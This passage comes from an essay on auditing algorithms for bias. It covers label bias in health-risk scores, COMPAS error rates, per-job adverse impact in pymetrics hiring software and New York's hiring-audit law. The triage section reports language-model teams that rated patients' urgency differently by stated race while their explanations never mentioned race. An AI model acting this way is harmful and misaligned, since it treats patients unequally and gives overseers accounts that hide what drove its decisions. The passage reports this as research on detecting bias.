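The bound can fail if the sample is small, if selection is very strong, or if some kinds of people never appear in the hospital's data. It also limits only the average error, so a model could stay within it and still do badly for a small group. Its most demanding assumption is that, among people who share the recorded characteristics that influence selection, being selected is unrelated to the outcome. That may be reasonable if age, income and insurance largely decide who goes to a hospital. It would not be reasonable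 for the heart patients, because their doctors were responding to symptoms that were missing from the ECG models' data, or for the pedestrians, unless officers recorded how nervous each person looked, including the people they did not stop.

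## What recorded data can and cannot show about bias

Researchers could find the bias in the health-risk algorithm because the hospital had diagnoses and blood tests as well as bills. Many auditors have only one record of the outcome, usually the same one the developer used as the label. Such an audit can fail however large the dataset is, because two different histories can leave identical records.

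### Two worlds with the same file

Suppose a hospital serves 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. Over a year, 40 people in group A and 30 in group B have high costs. The hospital's model predicts perfectly who will have high costs, so it flags only those 70 people for extra help.

In the full-care world, the 70 people with high costs are the ones who need care, and the model identifies them all. In the missed-care world, 40 people in each group need care, but ten of those in group B get none, perhaps because the clinic is too far away. The model leaves these ten out because their costs are low.

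| | Full-care world, A and B | Missed-care world, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| High costs | 40 and 30 | 40 and 30 |
| Flagged | 40 and 30 | 40 and 30 |
| Need care | 40 and 30 | 40 and 40 |
| Need care but not flagged | 0 and 0 | 0 and 10 |

The hospital's file contains the top two rows but not the bottom two. In both the full-care and missed-care worlds, the model makes no errors in either group and is perfectly calibrated when checked against cost, and the impact ratio is 0.75. Any new measure an auditor calculated from the file would also be the same in both worlds, because the file is the same. When checked against need, the model misses nobody in the full-care world but misses a quarter of the people in need in group B in the missed-care world.

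More data of the same kind would not help. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{missed care} \mid \text{file})}{P(\text{full care} \mid \text{file})} = \frac{P(\text{missed care})}{P(\text{full care})} \times \frac{P(\text{file} \mid \text{missed care})}{P(\text{file} \mid \text{full care})}.$$

Both worlds are equally likely to produce the file, so the last fraction is 1. Reading the file should therefore leave an auditor's odds unchanged, whether she started out thinking the two worlds equally likely or had read research on access to care and thought missed care nine times as likely.

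In the full-care world, an impact ratio of 0.75 would be a false alarm, although it is below the usual benchmark of 0.80 and might make her suspicious.

### Adding a blood test

If researchers gave everyone a blood test that detects need, adding the results to the data would distinguish the two worlds. In the full-care world, 40 people in group A and 30 in group B would test positive. In the missed-care world, 40 in each group would, including ten in group B with low costs.

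The researchers don't have to test everyone. If they tested 20 of the 70 unflagged people in group B, chosen at random, they would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missing ten. But they have to choose the people themselves, because tests that doctors had already ordered would miss the ten, who never saw a doctor. The biomarkers in the health study had this weakness.

Some files contain a second measurement. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests an audit for programs that learn to outline objects in images, such as skin lesions. The label is an outline drawn by a person, but the image also shows where the lesion is, so outlines that are too small for one group can stand out. When the researchers damaged one group's outlines moderately, the audit found the group and the direction of the errors. Its signals weakened when the damage was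 complete, and the researchers treat them as signs of possible bias, not estimates of its size. The hospital's file has no such second measurement if the ten missing people look healthy in every column.

### Two explanations for one lending score

The problem in the hospital example was the label, but Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) show in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that records can be ambiguous even when every label is correct. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only how often each combination of outcome, group and score occurs (their joint distribution). Tests based on selection rates, calibration or error rates are all oblivious.

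They construct two scenarios, which are easiest to follow if we imagine a bank deciding on loans. Two groups are equally large, and 88 per cent of one repay, compared with 12 per cent of the other. A is 1 for the group that repays more often and −1 for the other.

In the profiling scenario, the bank has a measure of each applicant's past financial activity, X. This reflects whether the person will repay, with some random error, and is otherwise unrelated to group. The bank can predict better by also using the applicant's group, so its score is R = X + A. In the wealth scenario, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, W, which the groups have in unequal amounts. The bank uses wealth alone, so R = W. In both scenarios, someone with a score of r repays with probability

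$$P(\text{repays} \mid R = r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2r}}.$$

In the profiling scenario, two applicants from different groups have the same financial record, 0.5, but one gets a score of 1.5 and the other −0.5, purely because of their groups. The bank therefore puts their chances of repaying at 95 and 27 per cent. In the wealth scenario, 1.5 and −0.5 measure only how rich two people are, and anyone equally rich gets the same score.

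Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that the scores match exactly. In the profiling scenario, scores in the group that repays more often cluster around 2 for people who repay and around 0 for people who default. Hardt and colleagues give that group's wealth the same two clusters, in the same proportions. Each combination of group, score and repayment is then as common in one scenario as in the other, so if the score fails an oblivious test in one, it must also fail in the other. They accept that this applies to their own proposed test, which requires equal error rates.

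Letting the auditor see the features barely helps. She could have columns for X, W and A in one file, but because W = X + A, the data would fit either profiling or a difference in wealth. To choose between these explanations, she has to know that one column records wealth and that wealth affects repayment. This is a serious problem for the diagnosis version of the separability claim, because the auditor can't tell the two explanations apart even though the bank has perfect labels.

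### Assumptions that connect records to people

An auditor without a second measurement must assume something about how the records relate to the people in order to reach a verdict. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that most of the field makes one of two such assumptions, often without saying so. They separate the traits a decision should depend on (the construct space) from the measurements of those traits (the observed space) and the resulting decisions (the decision space). For example, a college may care about an applicant's grit but have only her answers to a questionnaire about it.

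"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that measurements reproduce the real differences between people, apart from a small error. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups hardly differ in the trait itself, so that any large gap between them in the records comes from the measuring. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives both as formulas. If Y′ is the true outcome, Y the recorded one and Z a person's group, they are

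$$Y' = Y \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y' \perp Z,$$

where the second means that the true outcome is statistically independent of group. The full-care world satisfies the first formula and the missed-care world satisfies the second.

Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different guarantee. They define fairness as treating people similarly if they are similar in the trait. Suppose costs misstate the difference in need between any two patients by at most $200, and the score adds an error of at most $100. Two patients with equal need will then have scores at most $300 apart. This guarantee is useless in the missed-care world, because the costs of the ten missing people are off by the full price of their care.

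A rule that gives two groups similar decisions avoids discrimination between them only if the groups are equal. If they differ, the rule discriminates against the group with the stronger claim. An auditor who requires equal selection rates therefore assumes that the groups are equal, even if she doesn't intend to.

Even if the hospital correctly assumes that some people missed care, this may do little to help them. In the missed-care world, the hospital could flag ten more people in group B, so that 40 were flagged in each group. But the file doesn't distinguish the ten people in need from the 60 healthy people who also have low costs, so on average the hospital would find only one or two of the ten.

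Friedler and colleagues also allow for real differences between groups and biased measurement at the same time. The health-risk study seems to be an example. Costs understated Black patients' needs, and Black patients were also sicker on average, so it was wrong to assume either that the measurements were accurate or that the groups were equal. Assuming that groups are equal is sometimes a moral choice. A college may do so because it thinks a bad school should not count against an applicant, even if it believes that such applicants are less well prepared.

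### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure traits that nobody can observe, and they have developed ways to test assumptions of this kind. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Coston traces the idea to research on psychological testing in the 1950s. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply it to algorithms, including the one in the health-risk study. They divide it into seven aspects and stress that validity is a matter of degree. Five of the aspects bear directly on the use of cost as a measure of need:

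| Aspect | What it asks | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since sick people tend to cost more |
| Content validity | Does it cover the concept and nothing else? | No, because cost also reflects access to care |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something unrelated? | Probably, as only 18 per cent of those selected were Black |
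| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Poorly, because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | It worsens an existing gap in health care |

The remaining two are convergent validity, which is agreement with sound measurements of the same concept, and hypothesis validity, which is support for what researchers already believe about the concept.

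The evidence on discriminant validity is weaker than it appears. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the hospital's sample and 18 per cent of those selected, so the algorithm picked them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. An auditor comparing selection rates would have found no disadvantage to Black patients. The 18 per cent looks low only to someone who knows how much sicker the Black patients were. Content validity seems to matter most here, because an auditor could have questioned it before seeing any data, by asking what makes a patient expensive.

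Records alone can reveal some measurement problems. Jacobs and Wallach describe a fault that Human Rights Watch had reported in Universal Credit, a British benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started on the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date and repeating the calculation. A similar check would have raised doubts about a system for rating teachers, which gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

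These checks work because the results are inconsistent. The cost label was consistent, and wrong in the same direction every year.

Developers don't seem to look for this kind of error often. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness commonly acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct the outcomes they predict, found that they relied heavily on predictive performance to judge whether they had formulated a problem well. The hospital's model would meet that standard perfectly in the missed-care world.

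### Correct labels that answer the wrong question

A model can also mislead when its label is accurate and seems to be the right one. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained a neural network on records of actual deaths, and it predicted them well (AUC 0.86). But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

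Doctors thought the likely reason was that they often sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, knowing that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, and more of these patients survived there. Suppose 20 of every 100 asthma patients would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 5, while 10 of every 100 other patients die. The records would then make asthma look protective. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would deny asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

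The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if all patients got the same care. The records counted deaths correctly, but the patients had received different care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. He distinguishes it from the use of an obvious proxy such as cost, because here the label and the target are both deaths. A developer can't remove the bias by choosing a better label, since no hospital has records of whether patients would have died under care it did not give them.

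Collecting data on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem either, because the doctors would keep treating asthma patients the same way. A better model could even score worse on an ordinary calibration test. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that if patients are treated because of a high score, a model that correctly predicts untreated risk may appear to overestimate risk. In the asthma example, a correct prediction of 20 per cent would seem 15 percentage points too high.

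One could object that the neural network did what its developers had trained it to do. Tal answers that the doctors had a different question, and that developers should report accuracy in relation to that question. The case gives some support to technical analysis, since a program found the odd rule about asthma, but someone still had to know enough medicine to see that acting on it would be dangerous.

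### Whether a second measurement has the same problem

The blood test separated the two worlds because it followed need perfectly, which real measurements don't do. Scientists develop a test on particular groups of people, and doctors decide who gets it. X-ray grades for knee arthritis are also physical measurements, and they appear to miss some of the damage in Black patients' knees. If social conditions shape every measurement, adding another might seem only to add another bias.

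That would follow if all measurements were wrong about the same people. Suppose the blood test never gives a false positive but finds only half of the needy people in group B. In the missed-care world it would find 20 of the 40, fewer than the 30 found from the bills. But about five of those 20 would have low costs, whereas in the full-care world none would. The test is biased against the same group as the bills, but it still reveals that the bills miss patients, because it overlooks people for a different reason. It would fail to reveal this if it overlooked the same ten people, which would happen if the clinic tested only those who came in.

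False positives complicate this. If the test wrongly came back positive for 7 per cent of healthy people in group B, it would also produce about five positives among people with low costs in the full-care world. Analysts therefore need to know how often the test is wrong, which usually requires studying how it works.

Tal describes how physicists handle a similar problem in measuring time. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. More than a dozen of the world's best atomic clocks approximate this definition, and they tick at slightly different rates. Physicists don't treat any of them as exactly right. They study each clock's errors, for instance by changing the density of the atoms and predicting how the clock would run at zero density. After they correct for these errors, the clocks give consistent results.

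This is a good reply to the claim that imperfect measurements can't correct one another, but the comparison makes social data seem easier to correct than they are. Physicists have detailed theories of how clocks go wrong and can experiment on the clocks, whereas nobody has an equally good theory of why a patient avoids a clinic or a police officer makes an arrest.

Agreement between measurements is also weak evidence that they are accurate if they share a source of error. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that use arrests to represent crime, which would create false confidence in all of them. Surveys of drug use are more informative because the police don't produce them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely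 as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

People misreport things in surveys, sometimes more in one group than in another. Jacobs and Wallach mention a study of dating websites in which men exaggerated their height more often than women did, and by a larger amount. For the drug surveys to be consistent with unbiased arrests, black respondents would have to hide much more of their drug use than white respondents. That is possible, and researchers can investigate whether it's true.

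Schubert and colleagues took a similar approach with their untested heart patients. Besides cardiac events in general, they checked two narrower outcomes, death and events accompanied by a blood marker of heart damage. Both are imperfect signs of a missed diagnosis, but a doctor's decision not to test someone affects whether a death is recorded much less than whether a diagnosis is.

### How much hidden bias would change the result

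If no second measurement exists, an auditor can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong the label would have to be to change her conclusion. In the hospital example, let h be the number of needy people in group B who got no care. The model misses a share h/(30 + h) of the needy people in that group, which is zero if h is 0, 14 per cent if h is 5 and 25 per cent if h is 10. The auditor can't learn h from the file, but she can discuss with doctors whether 10 is plausible.

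Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS. They supposed that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested, and let α be the share of all white defendants who did so. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were right about black defendants and that nobody was arrested for a crime they hadn't committed. If n is the share of white defendants with no new arrest, and f is the share who had no new arrest but got a medium or high score, their true false positive rate must satisfy

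$$\frac{f - \alpha}{n - \alpha} \;\le\; \text{FPR}^{*} \;\le\; \frac{f}{n - \alpha}.$$

In ProPublica's data, 60.6 per cent of white defendants had no recorded reoffence, including 14.2 per cent of all white defendants who had medium or high scores. If a further 12 per cent of white defendants had reoffended without being recorded, white defendants would have reoffended as often as black defendants. The white false positive rate would then be about 5 per cent if these hidden reoffenders all had medium or high scores, and about 29 per cent if they all had low scores, compared with 45 per cent for black defendants. The white false negative rate would be between 37 and 60 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for black defendants. Under these assumptions, equal rates of reoffending would not remove the differences in error rates that ProPublica reported.

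Northpointe's defence, that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, is less secure. With the same α, the share of white defendants with such a rating who actually reoffended could be anywhere from 59 to over 90 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for black defendants. In the worst case, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to overturn the finding, in one standard test, that COMPAS was calibrated. This assumes that all 20 had a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the groups was already largest. If no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, 30 would be needed.

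Undetected reoffending could also make an unbiased score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 1,001 white reoffenders (6.9 per cent of the total) had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated. A court that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent overestimate might then introduce a bias in their favour.

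The calculation can't show whether 6.9 per cent is realistic or whether the hidden reoffenders are mostly white. That seems likely for drug offences, given the surveys. For violent crimes, police records from 16 states suggest the opposite, because police there arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to other measures and data problems. An auditor draws a diagram of which facts influence which others and sets a limit on the share of labels that could be wrong. A program then searches for the smallest and largest values a fairness measure could have, given the recorded data. The method can also account for people missing from the records and for other decisions by the same institution that affect the outcome. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, people in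 that group become more likely to default, and a model trained on the defaults will rate them as riskier.

Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. Every dataset had at least one of these three problems, and about 60 per cent had all three. In one experiment, they took a model trained to have equal error rates across groups and assumed that up to 5 per cent of labels could be wrong and up to 5 per cent of people could be missing from the data. Under those assumptions, the true gap in error rates could be as large as the measure allows, so the original audit had shown almost nothing about it. This is the worst case, and the real gap may be much smaller.

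Equal selection rates were the least sensitive measure, largely because they don't depend on the outcome label. Measures of how often a flag is correct were the most sensitive. But low sensitivity doesn't make a measure relevant. The hospital in the full-care world, for example, could measure its selection rates exactly and still wrongly infer bias from them.

An auditor can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic ones create false security. They recommend starting with as few as possible, to see which ones produce the result. For COMPAS, they tried assuming that all reoffenders of the same race are equally likely to be caught. Those caught would then be representative of all reoffenders of that race, and the range for the false negative rate would shrink to a single number. But the gap in arrest rates between Nashville and Memphis suggests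 that where someone lives affects their chance of being caught.

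## How the comparison an auditor chooses changes the finding

Even an auditor with complete and accurate records has to decide which people to compare. Two groups of researchers examined hiring software from pymetrics and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. The first reported in 2021 that the software had passed its audit. The second found in 2026 that about a tenth of the jobs it tested had a racial disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment guidelines. Both conclusions may be right, because the groups compared different people.

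### How the software screened applicants

Employers who used pymetrics had job applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. At least 50 of each employer's current staff in the role also played. Pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish the employees' results from those of other people in its database. The label was whether someone already worked in the role, which stood in for whether an applicant would do the job well. The software recommended any applicant who scored above 0.5. Employers probably rejected most of the others without reading their applications, since the average position attracted about 2,400.

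For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. About 40 per cent of the applicants stated their race.

### Pooled rates and rates for each position

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from White applicants, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the usual benchmark of 0.80. In an earlier analysis, the company's researchers had also pooled all the applications and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

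But people apply for particular jobs, and the American guidelines apply the four-fifths test to each job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for each position. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was too large to put down to chance, using the statistic

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)}}.$$

Here s₁ is a group's selection rate, s₂ is the rate of the most selected group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. A difference counts as statistically significant if the absolute value of z is at least 1.96.

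Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
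| Finance job | 35 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 0.61 |
| Both jobs together | 105 of 200 | 117 of 200 | 0.90 |

The finance job clearly fails the test, with an absolute z-score of about 3.1. The total passes because the 10 extra warehouse recommendations for Black applicants offset nearly half of the 22 missing finance ones, even though they don't help a Black applicant who wanted the finance job.

In the real data, 772 positions had enough applicants of known race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, and 82 of them (10.6 per cent) showed it. These positions were unusually popular and received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.7 per cent of their applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected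 group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Grouping jobs by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. Business and financial jobs had a passing overall ratio of 0.83 for Black applicants, although 14 per cent of the positions showed adverse impact.

Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that is absent within each job. A tool might recommend 80 per cent of warehouse applicants and 40 per cent of finance applicants, whatever their race. If 80 of 100 White applicants choose the warehouse and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose finance, the pooled rates are 72 per cent for White applicants and 48 per cent for Black applicants. The ratio of 0.67 fails the test, even though the tool recommends both groups at the same rate within each job.

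A defender of the verdict version of the separability claim can't avoid the choice of comparison by having an auditor run them all, because the more she runs, the more disparities she will find by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5 per cent, the number of positions with adverse impact fell from 136 to 82. Dividing the data also makes real disparities harder to detect. If a job has 40 Black and 40 White applicants, and the software recommends 18 of the Black applicants and 24 of the White applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75 but the absolute value of z is only 1.3. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would be 4.2. Someone has to decide which comparisons matter, and the case for testing each position is that employers use the software to fill one job at a time.

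The finding also depends on which groups the auditor compares. Among applications from Black women, 43.8 per cent went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, while the equivalent figure for Black applicants as a whole was 25.9 per cent. Part of the increase could arise because the test compares each group with the highest rate among a larger number of groups.

About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, which limits all these results. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have therefore underestimated the total adverse impact. It seems likely that they undercounted the people affected, but the selection rates could be wrong in either direction if people who withhold their race get different scores from those who state it.

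### Repeated rejections across employers

An auditor who tests one position at a time misses what happens to someone who applies for several. The company stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so several employers could assess a person on the same results. In rare cases, two employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other.

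Of the people who applied for four positions, the software rejected 10 per cent from all four. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the software's average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have been rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on the actual rejection rates of the positions involved, and found that more people than expected were rejected everywhere they applied, however many applications they made. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4 per cent, or about 21 people, were rejected from all ten.

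The researchers also had the company run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was rejected by every model. But if people applied more widely among jobs like those they had already tried, they would need 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

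For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. They found that complete rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently, and suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening. But the economists had designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would be rejected more often even by employers who used unrelated methods.

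Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they could not separate these explanations. They also did not test whether the games predict job performance, and did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations. Under American law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

### What the company-funded audit checked

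The audit that pymetrics passed had a narrower purpose. In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's source code and records from several client projects (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). The company funded the work through a grant to the auditors' university and paid in full before receiving the findings.

The auditors asked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and whether models used demographic data as features. They also asked whether a client could get a biased model past the test by supplying corrupt data, whether staff could release such a model by mistake or on purpose, and whether the company's handling of missing data could distort the test's results.

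The answers were mostly reassuring. The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models did not use demographic data. When the auditors fed in manipulated data, the software either corrected the resulting model or flagged it as biased. An employee could technically have skipped the test, but a second employee had to review each model and a checklist of more than 100 questions.

Wilson and colleagues had agreed beforehand that they would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job or how the company re-tested models already in use.

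The test takes place before an employer uses a model, and it compares groups of past players from the company's database, usually more than 10,000 people in all. To check it, Bommasani and colleagues compared the people who later applied for each job. A finance model might recommend 50 per cent of Black players and 55 per cent of White players in the database, and pass with a ratio of 0.91 between the two rates. But the same model could recommend only 35 per cent of the Black applicants for a job if they play differently from the Black players in the database.

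Wilson and colleagues saw this risk. They could not directly check whether the database resembled future applicants, but noted that the company said it re-tested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The later results suggest that this safeguard did not work well enough, or worked too late for people who had already applied. The two studies also used different cut-offs for a recommendation, which could explain some of the difference.

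The earlier audit gives a client good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it advertised. An applicant is more likely to care how the software treated the people who applied for the same job.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, allows an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different types of position. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example also appears to merge positions and employers, so a vendor could apparently publish a ratio like 0.90 without revealing the jobs in which one group did badly.

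When a tool scores applicants without recommending anyone, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

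The city does not let auditors estimate race from other information, the method Elzayn and colleagues used to find the disparity in tax audits. The law also does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

Researchers had trouble finding the audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) found 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios. Of these ratios, 96 per cent were above 0.80, and 20 per cent had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. Because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that it doesn't apply.

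In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. They found that missing demographic data could often conceal a violation of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 55 of 100 White applicants who stated their race, so the ratio of the selection rates is 0.91. If another 40 Black applicants left the question blank and the tool selected 8 of them, the true rate for Black applicants is 58 out of 140, or 41 per cent. If the White rate stays at 55 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.75, which is below four-fifths.

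The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. It also reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years. Operators correctly directed three of the 12 test calls that state auditors made to the complaint line. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but better enforcement would not by itself change which people the bias audits compare.

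### Changing only a patient's stated race

When an auditor compares groups of real people, a gap may reflect some relevant difference between them. If she can run the system herself, she can avoid this problem by submitting the same case twice with one detail changed, as Lighthouse Reports did with gender in Rotterdam. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) used this method in *Disparity Laundering* to test teams of language models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care.

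Wang and colleagues took 120 real cases from a hospital database and wrote versions that differed only in the patient's stated race, such as "a 47-year-old Black male". Each team had five copies of one model. Each copy first rated the patient's urgency separately, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then received some of the other copies' answers over two rounds and revised its own. A final step combined their answers into one decision. The study tested five models with four arrangements for which copies received which answers.

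All 20 combinations gave the Black version more urgent care on average. The gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level, so even the largest adds up to only about seven levels across 100 patients. The size of the gap depended on both the model and the arrangement, and no arrangement was reliably safer.

An audit that compared accuracy between groups would have missed this. On the 60 cases used to check accuracy, the average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.044 of a level. Two hypothetical patients illustrate how errors can match while decisions differ:

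| Correct level | Decision for Black version | Decision for White version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |

Each version has one error of one level, so accuracy is equal, but the Black version gets more urgent care both times.

Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing race from the case description it received, changed the gap by at most about 0.02. The earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Asking every copy to guard against its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a further test, the models wrote explanations for their answers. In cases where the final decisions differed, none of the 1,983 explanations mentioned race, so an auditor who read them would have found no sign of the problem.

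Leaving race out of the description removes the gap by construction, and it barely changed accuracy. Wang and colleagues favour giving each copy a different version of the patient and having the team combine the answers. When every copy saw all the others' answers, this reduced the gap between the copies given the Black and White versions by 67 to 94 per cent, which is a different measure from the gap between final decisions. For most emergency cases, leaving race out seems simpler, although other details in a file can still reveal it.

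The direction of the effect is very consistent, but the evidence is limited. The repeated runs used the same 120 cases, all from one source, and the five models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. The test also shows only that the stated race made a difference, not which version received the right level of care.

A test that changes only a patient's race would also have missed the bias in the health-risk algorithm. The algorithm doesn't use race, so the patient's score would stay the same and the algorithm would pass.

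### What each comparison requires

The findings so far depend on very different levels of access:

| Access | Finding | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Triage changes with stated race | Two versions of the same case |
| Outputs, with race and position | Adverse impact in particular jobs | Applicants for the same job |
| Outputs linked by applicant | Repeated rejections | One person's results at several employers |
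| Scores and recorded outcomes | Unequal error rates in COMPAS | Defendants with the same arrest outcome |
| Scores and a second measurement | Unequal health at the same risk score | Patients with the same score |
| The institution's own records | Doctors corrected little of the bias | Enrolled patients and those the score would have chosen |

The comparisons in the top three rows need no outcome labels, so they avoid label bias, but they cannot show whether a decision was correct. To find out whether the games predict job performance, a researcher would need employers' performance records. She would also face selective labels, because employers rarely hire people the software rejects.

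Summary figures are sometimes enough for an audit. *Access Denied* describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud using only tables of past decisions and outcomes. The results served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. When auditors use individual records, sample size matters a great deal. The paper reports simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, where the true rates at which Black and White people were flagged differed by 7 percentage points. More than 10 per cent of the simulated audits with 1,000 records identified the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25 per cent of those with 500 records.

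Company records are harder to get. An employer can test its own positions, but with the vendor's data, researchers could follow the same applicants across employers. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that pymetrics could remove confidential information from their paper but not block its publication. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

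## What happens when a measured bias is corrected

Amsterdam audited an algorithm for screening welfare applications, found a gap between groups, corrected it, and then tried the corrected version on real applicants. The city also measured the bias of the caseworkers already doing the job, which institutions rarely do before automating work. Galdón-Clavell notes that comparatively few public systems in use have been independently evaluated, so the case is valuable even though the project failed.

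Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents in January 2023, a few months before publishing its Rotterdam investigation, and the city handed them over immediately. Because privacy law prevented officials from sharing applicants' records, the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering and considered the results substantively the same.

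### The model and its training data

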